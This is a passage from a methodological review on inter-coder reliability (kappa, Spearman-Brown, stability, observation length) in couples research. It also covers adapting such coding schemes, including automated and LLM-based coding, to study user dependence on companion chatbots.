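| Cohen's kappa | .49 | .96 |

With the rare code, each coder marks 20 turns, or 2% of the total. Two people marking 2% of turns at random would both mark a turn .02 × .02 of the time and both leave it blank .98 × .98 of the time, so chance agreement is .0004 + .9604, or .9608. The coders' observed agreement is .98, so kappa is (.98 − .9608) ÷ (1 − .9608), or .49. With the common code, each coder marks half the turns, so chance agreement is only .5, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of (.98 − .5) ÷ (1 − .5), or .96.

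Krippendorff's alpha gives the same results to two decimal places. For the rare code, the coders produced 2,000 labels between them, 40 marks and 1,960 blanks. Two labels drawn at random would differ about 3.92% of the time. The coders differed on 2% of turns, so alpha is 1 − (.02 ÷ .0392), or .49.

Kappa is much lower for the rare code, even though the coders disagreed on exactly 20 turns in both checks. The lower score matters to someone using the rare code to find particular moments, because when one coder marks a turn, the other agrees only half the time, and the 970 turns that both left unmarked don't make those marks more reliable. If the aim is to describe a typical turn, it is reasonable to object that the lower kappa is unfair.

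A kappa for a rare code also depends on very few decisions. If both coders had marked four of the 20 turns they disagreed on, two that only the first had marked and two that only the second had, kappa would have risen from .49 to .63. A team that double-codes 10% of its sessions may have only a few examples of a rare code to compare, so it needs to double-code more material or accept a very uncertain kappa.

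Kappa from a test sample built to contain many examples of a rare code may not apply to ordinary material. Suppose that two coders each catch 90% of real exclusivity claims in chatbot conversations and wrongly mark 2% of other messages, and that their mistakes are independent. If half the messages in a sample are exclusivity claims, their kappa would be about .78. In ordinary conversations where 1% of messages are exclusivity claims, it would be about .27, even though the coders are just as skilled. Researchers should therefore report kappa together with how common the code was in the sample used to calculate it.

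### Reporting agreement for each code

A coding scheme can have a respectable overall kappa even when one of its codes is unreliable. In the example of Ruth and Colin, kappa for all the codes together was .66, but the first coder marked low-intensity hostility twice and the second never did. Treated as a yes-or-no question, that code has the coders agreeing on six of the eight turns (75%). Because the second coder always answers no, the agreement expected by chance is also 75%, so kappa is 0. These coders' data would be useless for a study of low-intensity hostility.

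Heyman objected that only about 20% of the relevant couples studies reported agreement for the constructs they analysed. Some of the others gave only a range, such as the lowest and highest kappa across all codes, so a reader interested in put-downs can't tell whether agreement on that code was at the top or the bottom of the range.

In an otherwise careful study, Ha and colleagues report average agreement for their coding scheme, but their analysis used the total time each teenager spent in negative or positive emotion. The teenagers showed only about eight seconds of negative emotion in a conflict discussion, so two coders could agree about nearly the whole discussion and still disagree about most of those eight seconds. The published averages don't rule this out, which makes it harder to interpret the finding that negative emotion did not predict break-ups.

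Heyman calls it dangerous to defend weak agreement between coders on the grounds that it mostly adds random noise. Researchers sometimes make this argument because noise tends to hide real effects, so an effect that appears anyway should be safe to believe. But many observational studies test dozens of relationships at once, and some of the tests will come out positive by luck. If the codes are also noisy, other teams may waste years trying to repeat a false result, or fail to repeat a real one. Coders may also confuse two codes, so that a finding about contempt is partly about anger.

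The right level for measuring agreement depends on how researchers will use the codes. Hartmann (1977) distinguishes agreement on single observations from the reliability of the total that researchers analyse, such as a count for a session. In the rare-code example, both coders would report a total of 20, although they marked the same turn only ten times. If their totals also matched across many other sessions, a researcher comparing couples' totals might be satisfied. But someone studying what happens right after each marked turn would need agreement on the turns themselves.

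### Adding more coders

Training makes each coder more accurate. Researchers can also average the ratings of several coders, so that one person's mistakes partly cancel out another's.

A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose that a coder's rating consists of a real difference between couples, with variance T, plus a random error, with variance E. The reliability of one coder, r, is T ÷ (T + E). If k coders rate the same couples and their errors are unrelated, averaging leaves T as it was and shrinks the error variance to E ÷ k. The reliability of the average is T ÷ (T + E ÷ k). Writing this in terms of r gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

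Reliability of k coders = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Baucom and colleagues tested the formula on ratings by 15 people with minimal training, who all watched the same 44 ten-minute conversations between couples. They calculated the average reliability of every possible team of two, three, four and so on. For overall relationship quality, teams of two had a reliability of .66, from which the formula predicts .49 for a single coder, .74 for three and .80 for four. The actual figures for three and four were slightly higher, at .77 and .82.

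The table shows how other codes compared. Figures in brackets are the formula's predictions from the two-coder result.

| Code | 2 coders | 4 coders | 7 coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship quality | .66 | .82 (.80) | Above .80 |
| Negative reciprocity | .66 | .80 (.80) | Above .80 |
| Positive reciprocity | .47 | .66 (.64) | .79 (.76) |
| Mutual avoidance | .41 | .61 (.58) | .81 (.71) |
| Man demands, woman withdraws | .40 | .54 (.57) | .68 (.70) |

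The formula is a decent planning tool, though its estimate for mutual avoidance was far off. The table also shows that some codes need many more coders than others. Four coders were enough to reach .80 for relationship quality, but seven were not enough for the pattern in which the man demands and the woman withdraws. The formula estimates that this code would need 12. Strangely, the reverse pattern, in which the woman demands and the man withdraws, reached .80 with only three. A team that chose its size based on relationship quality would therefore have had too few coders to measure man-demand/woman-withdraw reliably.

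Studies with more reliable codes need fewer participants, because measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. The observed correlation between X and Y is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of (reliability of X × reliability of Y). In an example from the *Enhancing Replicability* tutorial, a study with two coders needs about 158 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30. With perfect measurement, it would need about 85.

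Baucom and colleagues make a similar calculation for studies of change, such as whether couples become less hostile after therapy. In one of their scenarios, raising reliability from .6 to .8 cuts the number of couples needed by about 40%, from 16 to 10. The size of the reduction depends on the assumptions. If couples' starting behaviour is moderately related to how much they change, the number falls by less than a quarter, from 30 to 23.

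Using minimally trained coders makes large teams practical. These coders receive short definitions and rely on their own experience of how people behave, so they need little preparation and spend less time on each conversation. In *Reading Others' Emotions*, Waldinger, Hauser and colleagues (2004) had several untrained judges rate 47 marital discussions using 15 emotion words. The pooled ratings were reliable for four kinds of emotion: hostility, distress, empathy and affection. Individual judges may have been rather unreliable, but only the pooled ratings had to be reliable.

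This seems most promising for qualities that ordinary people know how to judge, such as whether someone is upset. It probably wouldn't work for a distinction that people learn mainly from a manual, such as the MICS rule that separates proposals to do more of something from proposals to do less. Baucom and colleagues also report that untrained coders' backgrounds affect their ratings more, and that training reduces this bias. Adding coders helps only if their biases differ. *From Bias to Brevity* (2026) links coder bias to the cost of coding, and considers how to balance bias against team size for short excerpts and full-length recordings of couples' conflicts.

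### Stability from one occasion to another

Even if coders agree perfectly about one argument, the people in it may have been having an unusually bad day. Agreement between coders cannot show whether those people behave similarly on other days, which researchers call a question of stability.

The closest thing to a direct test in Heyman's review is the study mentioned earlier, in which Wieder and Weiss recorded 14 couples twice, a week apart. They used four coders and generalizability analysis, which splits the variance in the codes by source, such as the couple, the coder or the occasion.

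| Source of variance | Positive behaviour | Negative behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between couples that held across both weeks | 36% | 44% |
| Individual couples changing from week to week | 46% | 26% |
| Everything else, including differences between coders | 18% | 30% |

The week by itself explained 1% or less of the variance for most codes, because some couples became more positive and others less positive, and the changes roughly cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at the average couple would have concluded that behaviour was stable.

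A single discussion can show only a limited amount about a couple, however good the coders are. If perfect coders removed all the variance in the bottom row, lasting differences between couples would still make up only 36 of the remaining 82 points for positive behaviour, or 44%, and 63% for negative behaviour. The Spearman-Brown formula, which applies to occasions as well as coders, suggests that researchers would need about five discussions to measure a couple's usual positivity with a reliability of .80, and about three for negativity. These numbers are very rough because they come from only 14 couples, but they suggest that a team with money for more coding should consider recording more discussions before hiring more coders.

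Week-to-week change isn't necessarily error, though. Heyman points out that watching a couple argue twice differs from giving someone the same intelligence test twice, because the couple may have changed topics or made up in between. Such changes make it harder to describe the couple in general, but they may be the most interesting part of the data for a researcher studying how the couple behaves when money is tight.

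Stability over longer periods may depend on the stage of the relationship. Heyman describes one study that observed married couples twice over four years and found about as much stability as Wieder and Weiss had found over a week. Another followed couples from before their wedding through the first five years of marriage and found little stability. Heyman suggests that these couples were still adjusting to marriage. Two studies can't settle this, but people who have just started using a companion chatbot may well be changing quickly too.

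Chat logs make it much easier to study how stable a person's behaviour is over time. Bringing a couple back to the laboratory five times is expensive, while a person's conversations with a chatbot may already cover months. A researcher who can code only 50 of someone's messages would learn more about their usual behaviour by taking ten from each of five weeks than by taking all 50 from one evening.

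### How long an observation must be

By convention, most couples researchers record 10 to 15 minutes of conversation. Heyman's group tested whether that is long enough in *How Much Observational Data is Enough?* (2001), using couples from a clinic, engaged couples and couples who were not distressed. They applied the Spearman-Brown formula again, with minutes of conversation in place of coders. A short recording is enough if different parts of a conversation give similar results. Otherwise, the formula estimates how much more time the researchers need.

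They found that 15 minutes was enough for reliable estimates of how often most RMICS codes occurred, and 10 minutes was enough for many. This is consistent with the large week-to-week changes that Wieder and Weiss found. As Heyman explains, 10 to 15 minutes is long enough to observe one situation. A longer recording of the same argument would show more clearly how the couple behaved that day, but not how they behave on other days.

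Even shorter excerpts, called thin slices, can sometimes replace a full recording. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* describes five studies that measured six kinds of nonverbal behaviour in one-minute slices and full five-minute videos, then compared how well each predicted other things the researchers had measured about people. One-minute slices predicted somewhat less well than the full videos, but the first two minutes combined predicted nearly as well for five of the six behaviours.

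The position of a slice can matter as much as its length. *Reliable and Valid Coding of Thin Slices of Video Footage* (Hirschmann, Kastner-Koller and colleagues, 2017) compared ten minutes of mother-child interaction with the rest of each video, which averaged about 40 minutes. Coders agreed satisfactorily on slices from the beginning or the middle, but not on those from the end. Only the middle slices gave the same results as the longer footage, so coders could agree on the opening ten minutes even though they did not represent the whole session.

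These results come from frequent behaviours among people in the same room. They are little help in deciding how many chatbot messages a coder should read, especially for a behaviour that appears once in several hundred messages. But the same method would be easy to apply to chatbot conversations. Researchers could code a few hundred long chat histories in full, check how well samples of different sizes reproduce the full results, and choose a sample size for each code.

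### Errors that coders share

Averaging coders' ratings reduces mistakes only when the coders make different ones. Suppose several coders rate couples for hostility, and all of them tend to mistake loudness for hostility. In each coder's ratings, 40% of the variance comes from real hostility, 20% from loudness and 40% from slips that differ from coder to coder. The interrater reliability would be .60, because hostility and loudness both affect all the coders' ratings in the same way.

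| Size of team | Reliability from agreement | Share of variance due to real hostility |
|---|---|---|
| One coder | .60 | 40% |
| Four coders, averaged | .86 | 57% |
| Unlimited coders, averaged | 1.00 | 67% |

With enough coders, agreement becomes perfect, but a third of what they measure is still loudness. The Spearman-Brown formula can't be used to detect this because it counts everything the coders' ratings have in common as a real difference between couples.

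Training reduces individual errors, but it can also create shared ones. RMICS2 coders are taught to treat withdrawal as hostility, so a well-trained team would code Colin's silence as hostile almost every time. If he was silent because he was trying not to cry, the whole team would be wrong. The second coder in the earlier example, who thought he looked dejected, would have been right, but the disagreement would have lowered the team's kappa. The trainer would probably have corrected that coder in a weekly meeting.

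Researchers can look for errors that coders share by comparing the codes with evidence from outside the coding team, such as ratings by the people in the recording. Baucom and colleagues describe studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which partners watched themselves on video and rated their own behaviour. The partners' ratings generally correlated only modestly with those of trained coders.

When Ruth and the coders disagree, it isn't obvious whom to believe. Ruth may know from ten years of marriage that Colin goes quiet when he is ashamed, which no coder could learn from a ten-minute video. But Heyman describes a bias called sentiment override, in which unhappy partners notice almost nothing except each other's negative behaviour and take even neutral or kind remarks badly. If Ruth has this bias, she may see contempt in a silence that two coders would correctly read as shame.

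## Which codes carry over from couples to a person and a chatbot?

Bakeman and Gottman (2009) argue in *Developing a coding scheme* that a coding scheme is a hypothesis, and that no amount of statistics can make up for a scheme that draws the wrong distinctions.

Some of the assumptions behind couples' coding schemes look odd when one partner is a chatbot. MICS was based on the belief that marriage is an exchange of rewards and punishments. By that standard, a chatbot that is warm in every message is close to an ideal spouse. RMICS2, the seven-code scheme described earlier, treats agreement as constructive problem discussion. If a user writes that all her friends secretly despise her and the chatbot agrees, a coder following the manual might mark the reply as constructive.

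AI companies could borrow couple researchers' procedures, their codes, or their evidence that the codes measure something important. The procedures carry over almost unchanged. It makes sense to have coders work separately, report agreement for each code and check for drift, whether the conversation is between partners or with a chatbot. The choice of coders needs more thought. Baucom and colleagues describe the idea of coders as "cultural informants", who recognise behaviour partly from their own experience. Nearly everyone has watched a couple argue, but many adults have never confided in a companion chatbot, and some may find even ordinary use disturbing. A team should probably include a few people who have used one.

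The evidence that the codes are valid carries over least well. Researchers who study couples usually validate a code by checking whether it correlates with satisfaction, on the assumption that satisfied couples are doing well. That assumption may fail with chatbots. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The participants came from social media groups for companion chatbots, so they may have been unusually devoted. But if the pattern is general, a code that correlates with satisfaction could be measuring contentment, dependence or both.

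Loneliness creates a similar problem, because lonely people may write to a chatbot in ways that look dependent even when they aren't. Baucom and colleagues discuss this kind of problem for depression. Depressed people are more likely to be in unhappy relationships, so researchers who want to show that a way of talking is specific to depression must also measure unhappiness with the relationship. Otherwise, they may attribute behaviour to depression when it comes from a bad marriage. A code for dependence should likewise distinguish dependent users from other users who are equally lonely.

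### Losing the voice and face

Chatbot users mostly type, while the couples' schemes rely heavily on tone and expression. In Heyman and colleagues' RMICS2 manual, a wife who says in a neutral voice that she and her husband never communicate is coded as discussing a problem constructively, but if she says it with exasperation, she is coded as hostile. The manual shows the difference by printing "NEVER" in capitals. People who type can do the same, so text doesn't remove tone entirely.

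Withdrawal is harder to see in text. RMICS2 coders look for someone who stares into space, avoids eye contact, tenses up or stops nodding and murmuring while the other person talks. A chat log contains none of this, though it does preserve more emphatic withdrawal, such as "I don't want to talk about it anymore!"

In 2020, a doctoral researcher in family sciences adapted the Interactional Dimensions Coding System, a global rating scheme for couples, for text chat and tested it on logs of couples discussing a problem online for 15 minutes. After reading 48 of the logs, the researcher judged that the couples behaved much as they do face to face and added examples from text chat to the manual. Four trained coders then applied the revised scheme to 43 logs, rating each partner from 1 to 9 on nine dimensions and each couple on five more, such as negative escalation and commitment.

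| | Agreement between coders (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Positive affect, negative affect, problem solving, support/validation, denial, conflict, communication skills | Good or excellent |
| All five ratings of the couple | Good or excellent |
| Dominance, withdrawal | Fair or poor |

This is encouraging for most of the scheme, especially for affect, which might seem to depend most on the face. The failures on dominance and withdrawal have at least two possible explanations: coders may be unable to recognise them without seeing people, or the couples may have differed too little on them. Fifteen minutes of polite typing for a study may not bring out much of either behaviour, and the ICC falls when the cases are alike. If the real differences between people have a variance of 4 and the coders' errors have a variance of 1, the ICC is 4 ÷ 5, or .80. If the real variance is only 1, the same coding errors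 give an ICC of 1 ÷ 2, or .50.

Couples seem to cope well with text. In *Face to Face Versus Computer-Mediated Communication*, 22 couples talked both face to face and by text in a laboratory and were about equally satisfied with each. But they knew their partners well. A wife may know that her partner is upset when he writes "fine." with a full stop, while a coder who doesn't know him would see only agreement.

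The weakness of the dominance and withdrawal dimensions is a problem for studying dependence, because dominance bears on whether a person is losing autonomy and withdrawal bears on whether they can step away. Silence is even more ambiguous in a chatbot log than between spouses. A user who stops replying late at night may have been hurt by the last message or may have fallen asleep.

It makes sense to replace the broad ratings with specific acts that are visible in the text. A coder can reliably spot a user who writes "I need to stop talking to you so much", or a chatbot that asks someone to stay after they have said goodnight. Coders could also break dominance into a short list of acts, such as giving orders or overriding a stated preference. Smith and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 35,000 negative reviews of Replika, 800 of which reported some form of sexual harassment. Some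 of the reviewers said that the chatbot had ignored their wish for a platonic relationship. A coder can identify that without video if the log includes the user's earlier request.

### A partner with no needs

Replacing a human partner with a chatbot causes deeper problems than changing the medium. Smith and colleagues compare people's bonds with chatbots to a definition from relationship science, under which a relationship is close if the partners' influence on each other is strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting.

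Relationships with chatbots easily meet the requirement for frequent contact. In one small survey, 19 Replika users averaged two to three hours a day. Some of the bonds also last. In another survey, 92 users of companion chatbots had been in their relationships for about six months on average. Conversations range from science to sex, although a person and a chatbot can do little together except talk. Smith and colleagues also found that the chatbots' poor memory stopped these relationships from building on a shared past, but they expected technology to remove this limit soon.

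The comparison fails for mutual influence. A chatbot can change a person's mood and habits, but the person can change only what the chatbot writes. The chatbot needs nothing, so its user never has to compromise or give anything up for it. Smith and colleagues note that such sacrifices can strengthen a human relationship. In *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, Keeler and Murphy (2026) pose as a research question whether people will socialise less if they can have a relationship's benefits without this effort.

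Warmth also means something different when a partner gives it unconditionally. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, people spent 20 minutes with a human face to face, a human online or a Replika chatbot. The chatbot conversations were the most positive in tone, yet participants liked the human partners more and found them more responsive. Smith and colleagues suggest that warmth is less rewarding from a partner that would have been warm to anyone. If so, coders could agree perfectly on how positive a chatbot's messages were and still learn little about the person's bond with it.

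Unlike a conversation between a couple, a conversation with a chatbot also involves the company that runs it. Microsoft judges its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of turns in a session, and the average rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth. Some companion apps unlock new features for people who use them more, or have the chatbot act as though it needs a daily visit. A husband who says "don't go yet" presumably wants his wife to stay. A chatbot may produce the same words because its developer wanted longer sessions, or because its training text included many scenes of lovers saying goodbye. Since a coder can't tell which, the code should record only that the chatbot asked the user to stay, not why.

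The table shows how this reasoning applies to eight behaviours. Each verdict is a judgement about the code's definition, so a code that transfers would still need new evidence about what it predicts.

| Code | Between two partners | Between a person and a chatbot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | Anger, contempt or blame aimed at the partner | Abusive language in either direction, with no claim about intent | Needs redefinition |
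| Demand/withdraw | One partner presses for change while the other pulls away | No close counterpart | Fails |
| Self-disclosure | Telling the partner something personal | The user tells the chatbot something personal | Transfers |
| Support seeking | Asking the partner for comfort or advice | Asking the chatbot for comfort or advice | Transfers |
| Validation | Showing that the partner's feelings make sense | The same, with a separate code for agreeing with the user's beliefs | Transfers |
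| Dominance | Controlling the partner or the conversation | Specific acts, such as overriding a stated preference | Needs redefinition |
| Exclusivity | Needing to be the partner's only attachment | Saying that only the chatbot can meet some need | Needs redefinition |
| Distress at separation | Anxiety when the partner is away or might leave | Distress at being unable to use the chatbot for a while | Needs redefinition |

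The evidence on whether a code carries over is strongest for self-disclosure. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which people told a secret to either a human or a chatbot, and human coders rated the disclosures as equally intimate. The code therefore seems to identify the same behaviour with both partners, but the partner's response normally differs. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), a study of couples who chatted with a chatbot's help, describes disclosure between people as inherently reciprocal and says that one-sided disclosure can feel uncomfortable. A chatbot has no childhood or fears to reveal. Sentences it produces that read like disclosures should therefore have a separate code, with a name that doesn't imply there is anything to disclose.

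Validation was among the dimensions that carried over to text chat. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports on research in which feeling understood and validated by a chatbot tended to make users feel closer to it. Agreement is coded separately because "that sounds humiliating" and "yes, they are all against you" are both supportive in tone, but only the second endorses a belief that may be false.

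Hostility needs a new definition because the one used for couples depends partly on intent. The RMICS2 manual defines psychological abuse as communication that is meant to cause another person psychological pain, or that someone perceives as meant to. A man who swears at Replika to see what it will do may not intend to cause pain, since he thinks there is nobody to hurt. Insults from the chatbot fit the couples definition better because the user may feel attacked.

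Demand/withdraw does not carry over because it requires someone who wants to avoid the argument. A chatbot that refuses a request still replies at once and at length. The nearest case may be from 2023, when the company behind Replika temporarily removed erotic role-play. A user who kept pressing for it, and whose chatbot kept changing the subject, would produce a log that looked like demand/withdraw. In couples, the pattern is a reason for a therapist to work on how the two partners argue. Here the resistance came from a product decision, which the user could not have reversed by arguing differently.

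RMICS2 has no separate code for exclusivity or distress at separation, the two concepts closest to unhealthy dependence. The case for coding them comes largely from other kinds of research on dependence between people. The review *Problematic Love Behaviors and Correlated Factors* cites one study that linked emotional dependence to a need for exclusivity and asymmetry in the relationship, and another that linked it to separation anxiety. Designers of a chatbot scheme can borrow these concepts, but they will have to write most of the coding rules themselves.

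In a marriage, some exclusivity is part of the agreement, whereas a chatbot talks to millions of people and has no friendships that could make its user jealous. Research on patients may be a better source for an exclusivity code than research on couples, because therapy is also a one-sided relationship in which one person discloses and the other helps. *Patients' care dependency in mental health care* proposes three dimensions of dependency: submissiveness, an emotional form that includes clinging, and a "lack of perceived alternatives". The third is a usable definition of exclusivity with a chatbot, because it covers a user who writes "nobody else would understand this" but not one who writes "you're my favourite".

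Coders would have to distinguish a short separation from a permanent loss. After Replika's 2023 change, the share of negative posts on its Reddit forum rose and stayed high for nearly a month. People who felt their companion had become someone else were more likely to describe something like mourning. Such grief is a relational harm, but the widower from the first section, who was not unhealthily dependent, might feel it too. Panic during a two-hour outage would be better evidence of dependence.

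### When depending on someone is healthy

Relationship science also gives grounds for objecting to the whole idea of detecting dependence, because people in good relationships depend on each other all the time. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), the psychologist Brooke Feeney went further and hypothesized that people become more independent when a partner accepts their dependence at moments of need, for instance by noticing distress and responding sensitively.

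Feeney tested this in two studies of couples. Partners reported how they treated each other's needs, and observers coded that behavior in the laboratory. She also varied the help that people received from a partner while they worked alone on a task, to see how they responded. She then followed couples for six months to see whether people whose partners had accepted their dependence pursued their own goals more independently. Across these methods, people with accepting partners were less dependent and more self-sufficient.

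In *Social support is a balancing act*, Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues (2022), including Feeney, apply the idea to attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being rejected or abandoned. They argue that partners can ease this anxiety by supporting a person's independence as well as their dependence. A partner who comforts someone before a job interview and then drives them to it does both. Support for independence also matters when the partner is a chatbot.

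It isn't clear that the paradox holds for chatbots. It might, because they are always available, and people may take more risks when they are confident that help is there. Smith and colleagues quote a socially anxious Replika user who had begun to do things that used to seem too frightening. But in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more were socialising less by the end, although the trial could not show which caused which. Unlike chatbots, human partners also get tired, go to work and have their own reasons for wanting the other person to be independent. If the paradox depends on any of that, chatbots could instead make people more dependent.

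Even if the question stays open, the paradox rules out coding dependence by counting how often a person asks for comfort, which is the most obvious method. Suppose two people each write to a chatbot the night before an interview to say they are terrified. One goes to the interview and reports back to the chatbot the next evening. The other cancels and spends the day chatting with it. Their first messages would receive the same code, and the count might be higher for the person who went, because she had more to talk about.

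A code for dependence therefore has to cover what happens after the request, so the unit of analysis should be longer than a single message, probably several weeks of conversations. The scheme also needs codes that count in a user's favour, such as mentioning plans with friends or making a decision without asking the chatbot first. The nurse who vents after night shifts would receive many support-seeking codes but also many favourable ones, while the student who has stopped calling his sister would receive few favourable ones. A lack of favourable codes is weak evidence of dependence on its own, though, because some people don't mention their friends to a chatbot.

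### Coding the chatbot's messages

Researchers who study couples started recording conversations because questionnaires had told them little. Williamson quotes an early team who wrote, "We need to look at what people do with one another". A classifier that uses only the user's messages misses how the user and chatbot respond to each other, and its results can make the chatbot's influence look like a trait of the user.

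Self-disclosure is a good example. In a three-week experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, researchers varied how much a chatbot appeared to disclose about itself. When it disclosed, participants disclosed more in return and felt the relationship was more intimate. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that when participants discussed emotional topics and believed they were talking to a human, AI-written replies made them feel closer than human-written ones did. The AI's replies contained more self-disclosure, and follow-up analyses suggested that this led participants to disclose more. Telling people they were talking to an AI weakened the effect on closeness but did not remove it.

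If a company released a chatbot that confided more, its users would probably confide more too. Someone who coded only the users' side of the conversations could report growing attachment, and might look for its cause in the users' lives rather than in the chatbot.

Chatbots also tend to follow the user's mood. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, collected more than 30,000 screenshots of chatbot conversations that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used a classifier to score each turn for emotions such as joy, sadness and anger. The chatbots' emotions closely matched the users', and their replies were consistently affirming, though some exchanges resembled abusive relationships. Between spouses, hostility that follows hostility signals distress. A chatbot that answers sadness with sadness may be comforting the user or helping them brood, and coders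 can't tell which from the matching emotions alone.

The screenshots are also limited because people choose which conversations to post and the typical dialogue had only five turns. Some of the matching may come from the topic, since both sides of a conversation about a funeral will use sad words whether or not either is responding to the other.

A more direct approach is to code the user's behavior and the chatbot's response as a pair. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that assigns each user message to one of five categories and each chatbot message to one of seven.

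| User's message | Chatbot's message |
|---|---|
| Distress with an external trigger | Boundary, pushback or referral to outside help |
| Internal distress | Caring about the relationship with the user |
| Seeking help | Practical support, such as advice |
| Expressing a significant belief | Follow-up question |
| Not vulnerable | Emotional validation |
| | Agreement with a belief |
| | Other |

Two of the researchers developed the categories over ten rounds of 100 turns each, starting from existing schemes and adding, merging and splitting codes. This is much closer to what Bakeman and Gottman recommend than adopting a finished scheme. The coder sees up to four earlier turns as context. Pairing the codes lets researchers find cases in which a user states a belief about themselves and the chatbot endorses it. A simple count of agreement would not separate these cases from agreement about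 trivial topics such as the weather.

Chu and colleagues had an LLM apply the scheme to about 47,000 turns from Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond in each way to each kind of user message, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would best explain a chatbot's replies. These estimates serve much the same purpose as sequence analysis of couples.

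When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1's estimated probability of offering practical support was 30 percentage points higher than Replika's and 25 points higher than Character.AI's. Replika tended to ask questions and express care, while Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its users create their own characters. Some of these differences may come from how the conversations were collected. The GPT-4.1 conversations were part of a controlled study, while users of the other two apps chose which conversations to donate.

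The GPT-4.1 data are more useful for studying change because 110 participants talked to the same chatbot every week for four weeks. The chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions over that period. When the distress was internal, it increasingly set boundaries or suggested outside help instead of challenging what the user had said. A user whose messages stayed the same would have received different replies by the fourth week, and coding only the user's messages would have missed that change.

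The weakest code was for boundaries, pushback and referral. Judged against the two researchers' own coding, the LLM found only 29% to 34% of these messages, although 85% to 92% of those it flagged were correct. The true rates are therefore probably higher than reported. Anyone using the scheme to show that a chatbot never challenges its users would need human coders to check the LLM's coding.

The scheme was also designed for vulnerable moments in general, and it lacks at least one category needed to detect dependence. Suppose the student tells a chatbot that he misses his sister. It could reply "I'm always here for you", or it could say that missing her makes sense and that she might like a call tonight. A coder might label the first reply as caring and the second as advice, but the scheme has no category for encouraging a user to turn to other people. By Feeney's account of good support,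 a scheme for dependence would need that category most.

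## Can machines apply the codes as well as trained people?

Engineers began automating couples coding well before companion chatbots became popular. They worked mainly with recordings of the 134 distressed couples mentioned earlier, from the UCLA/UW Couple Therapy Research Project. Trained people had already rated these couples with the CIRS and SSIRS, so engineers could train a program on some couples and test whether its ratings of others matched the human ones.

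### From a recording to a score

In the process Baucom and colleagues describe, a program separates speech from background noise, works out who is speaking and converts the speech to text. It also measures qualities of the voice, such as tone. A statistical model trained on human-rated sessions then uses the words and voice measurements to score a behaviour such as blame.

The human raters had scored whole sessions, so nobody had marked the moments when a husband blamed his wife. *Sparsely Connected and Disjointly Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2016) deals with this by estimating a rating for each short stretch of sound and averaging the estimates. Nallan Chakravarthula and colleagues did something similar with transcripts, moving a window of 3 to 100 words along everything one partner said and estimating a rating at each position. The simpler of their two models compared the phrases in the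 window with those of people the raters had scored high or low.

The researchers then reduced hundreds of estimates to a single session score. The median worked best for positive and negative emotion. The maximum worked best for dominance, which suggests that a few striking moments can make someone seem dominant.

Baucom and colleagues report that scores from this kind of program correlate with trained coders' ratings at up to .82, but typical results are lower. When Nallan Chakravarthula and colleagues used all 1,325 sessions with complete ratings, correlations averaged about .5 for negative behaviours and .4 for positive ones. For problem-solving and low mood, they ranged from .1 to .53. A correlation of .5 means that the program's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings. However, the program used only words, while the human raters had also seen faces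 and heard voices.

### Why some tests flattered the programs

Many tests left out the sessions that were hardest to judge. Nallan Chakravarthula, Baucom and Georgiou (2018), in *Modeling Interpersonal Influence of Verbal Behavior in Couples Therapy Dyadic Interactions*, kept only the sessions rated in the top and bottom 20% for negativity. The best version of their program classified these 280 sessions as high or low in negativity with 88.9% accuracy.

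A rough calculation shows how much testing only the extreme sessions raises the program's accuracy. Suppose that the human ratings and the program's scores both follow bell curves, and the program judges whether a session is more or less negative than average. If it classifies 89% of the extreme sessions correctly, it would classify 74% of all sessions correctly. It would classify only 64% of the middle sessions that the test left out correctly, and most couples are in the middle.

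*Unsupervised Speech Representation Learning for Behavior Modeling using Triplet Enhanced Contextualized Networks* (2021) uses the same selection for five behaviours and attributes it to a 2013 study. Baucom and colleagues cite that study as an example of the work behind the .82 correlation, so the selection may have raised that figure too.

The 2018 test is still useful for comparing two programs on the same sessions. The program that took the partner's words into account was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the one that used only the rated person's words. The difference is only seven sessions, but it is consistent with the argument for coding both sides of a conversation.

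### Coding motivational interviews

Researchers have also automated the coding of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. Coders label what the counsellor does, for example asking an open question or reflecting back what the client said.

*Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021) describes a system that takes a recording and counts how often each code occurs. Its counts correlated with human counts at .45 on average, or .57 without the sessions that failed a quality check. The system often missed very short turns, which made one code look rarer than it was. Typed conversations avoid this problem because the turns are already separate and in text.

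Researchers can put the coding manual in an LLM's prompt, so the model does not need a large set of labelled sessions. In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. They chose two practice sessions, containing 72 counsellor messages, from a Colombian school programme on alcohol and drugs. Certified counsellors had conducted the sessions in Spanish with a chatbot that simulated a teenager.

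GPT-4.1 and two certified counsellors with more than five years' experience coded the messages separately. They could give a message several codes. The table shows how many messages each coder marked and the kappa for each pair of coders.

| Code | Messages marked (coder 1, coder 2, GPT-4.1) | Kappa, two humans | Kappa, GPT-4.1 and coder 1 | Kappa, GPT-4.1 and coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 14, 14, 14 | .91 | .91 | .91 |
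| Affirmation | 13, 11, 14 | .70 | .77 | .66 |
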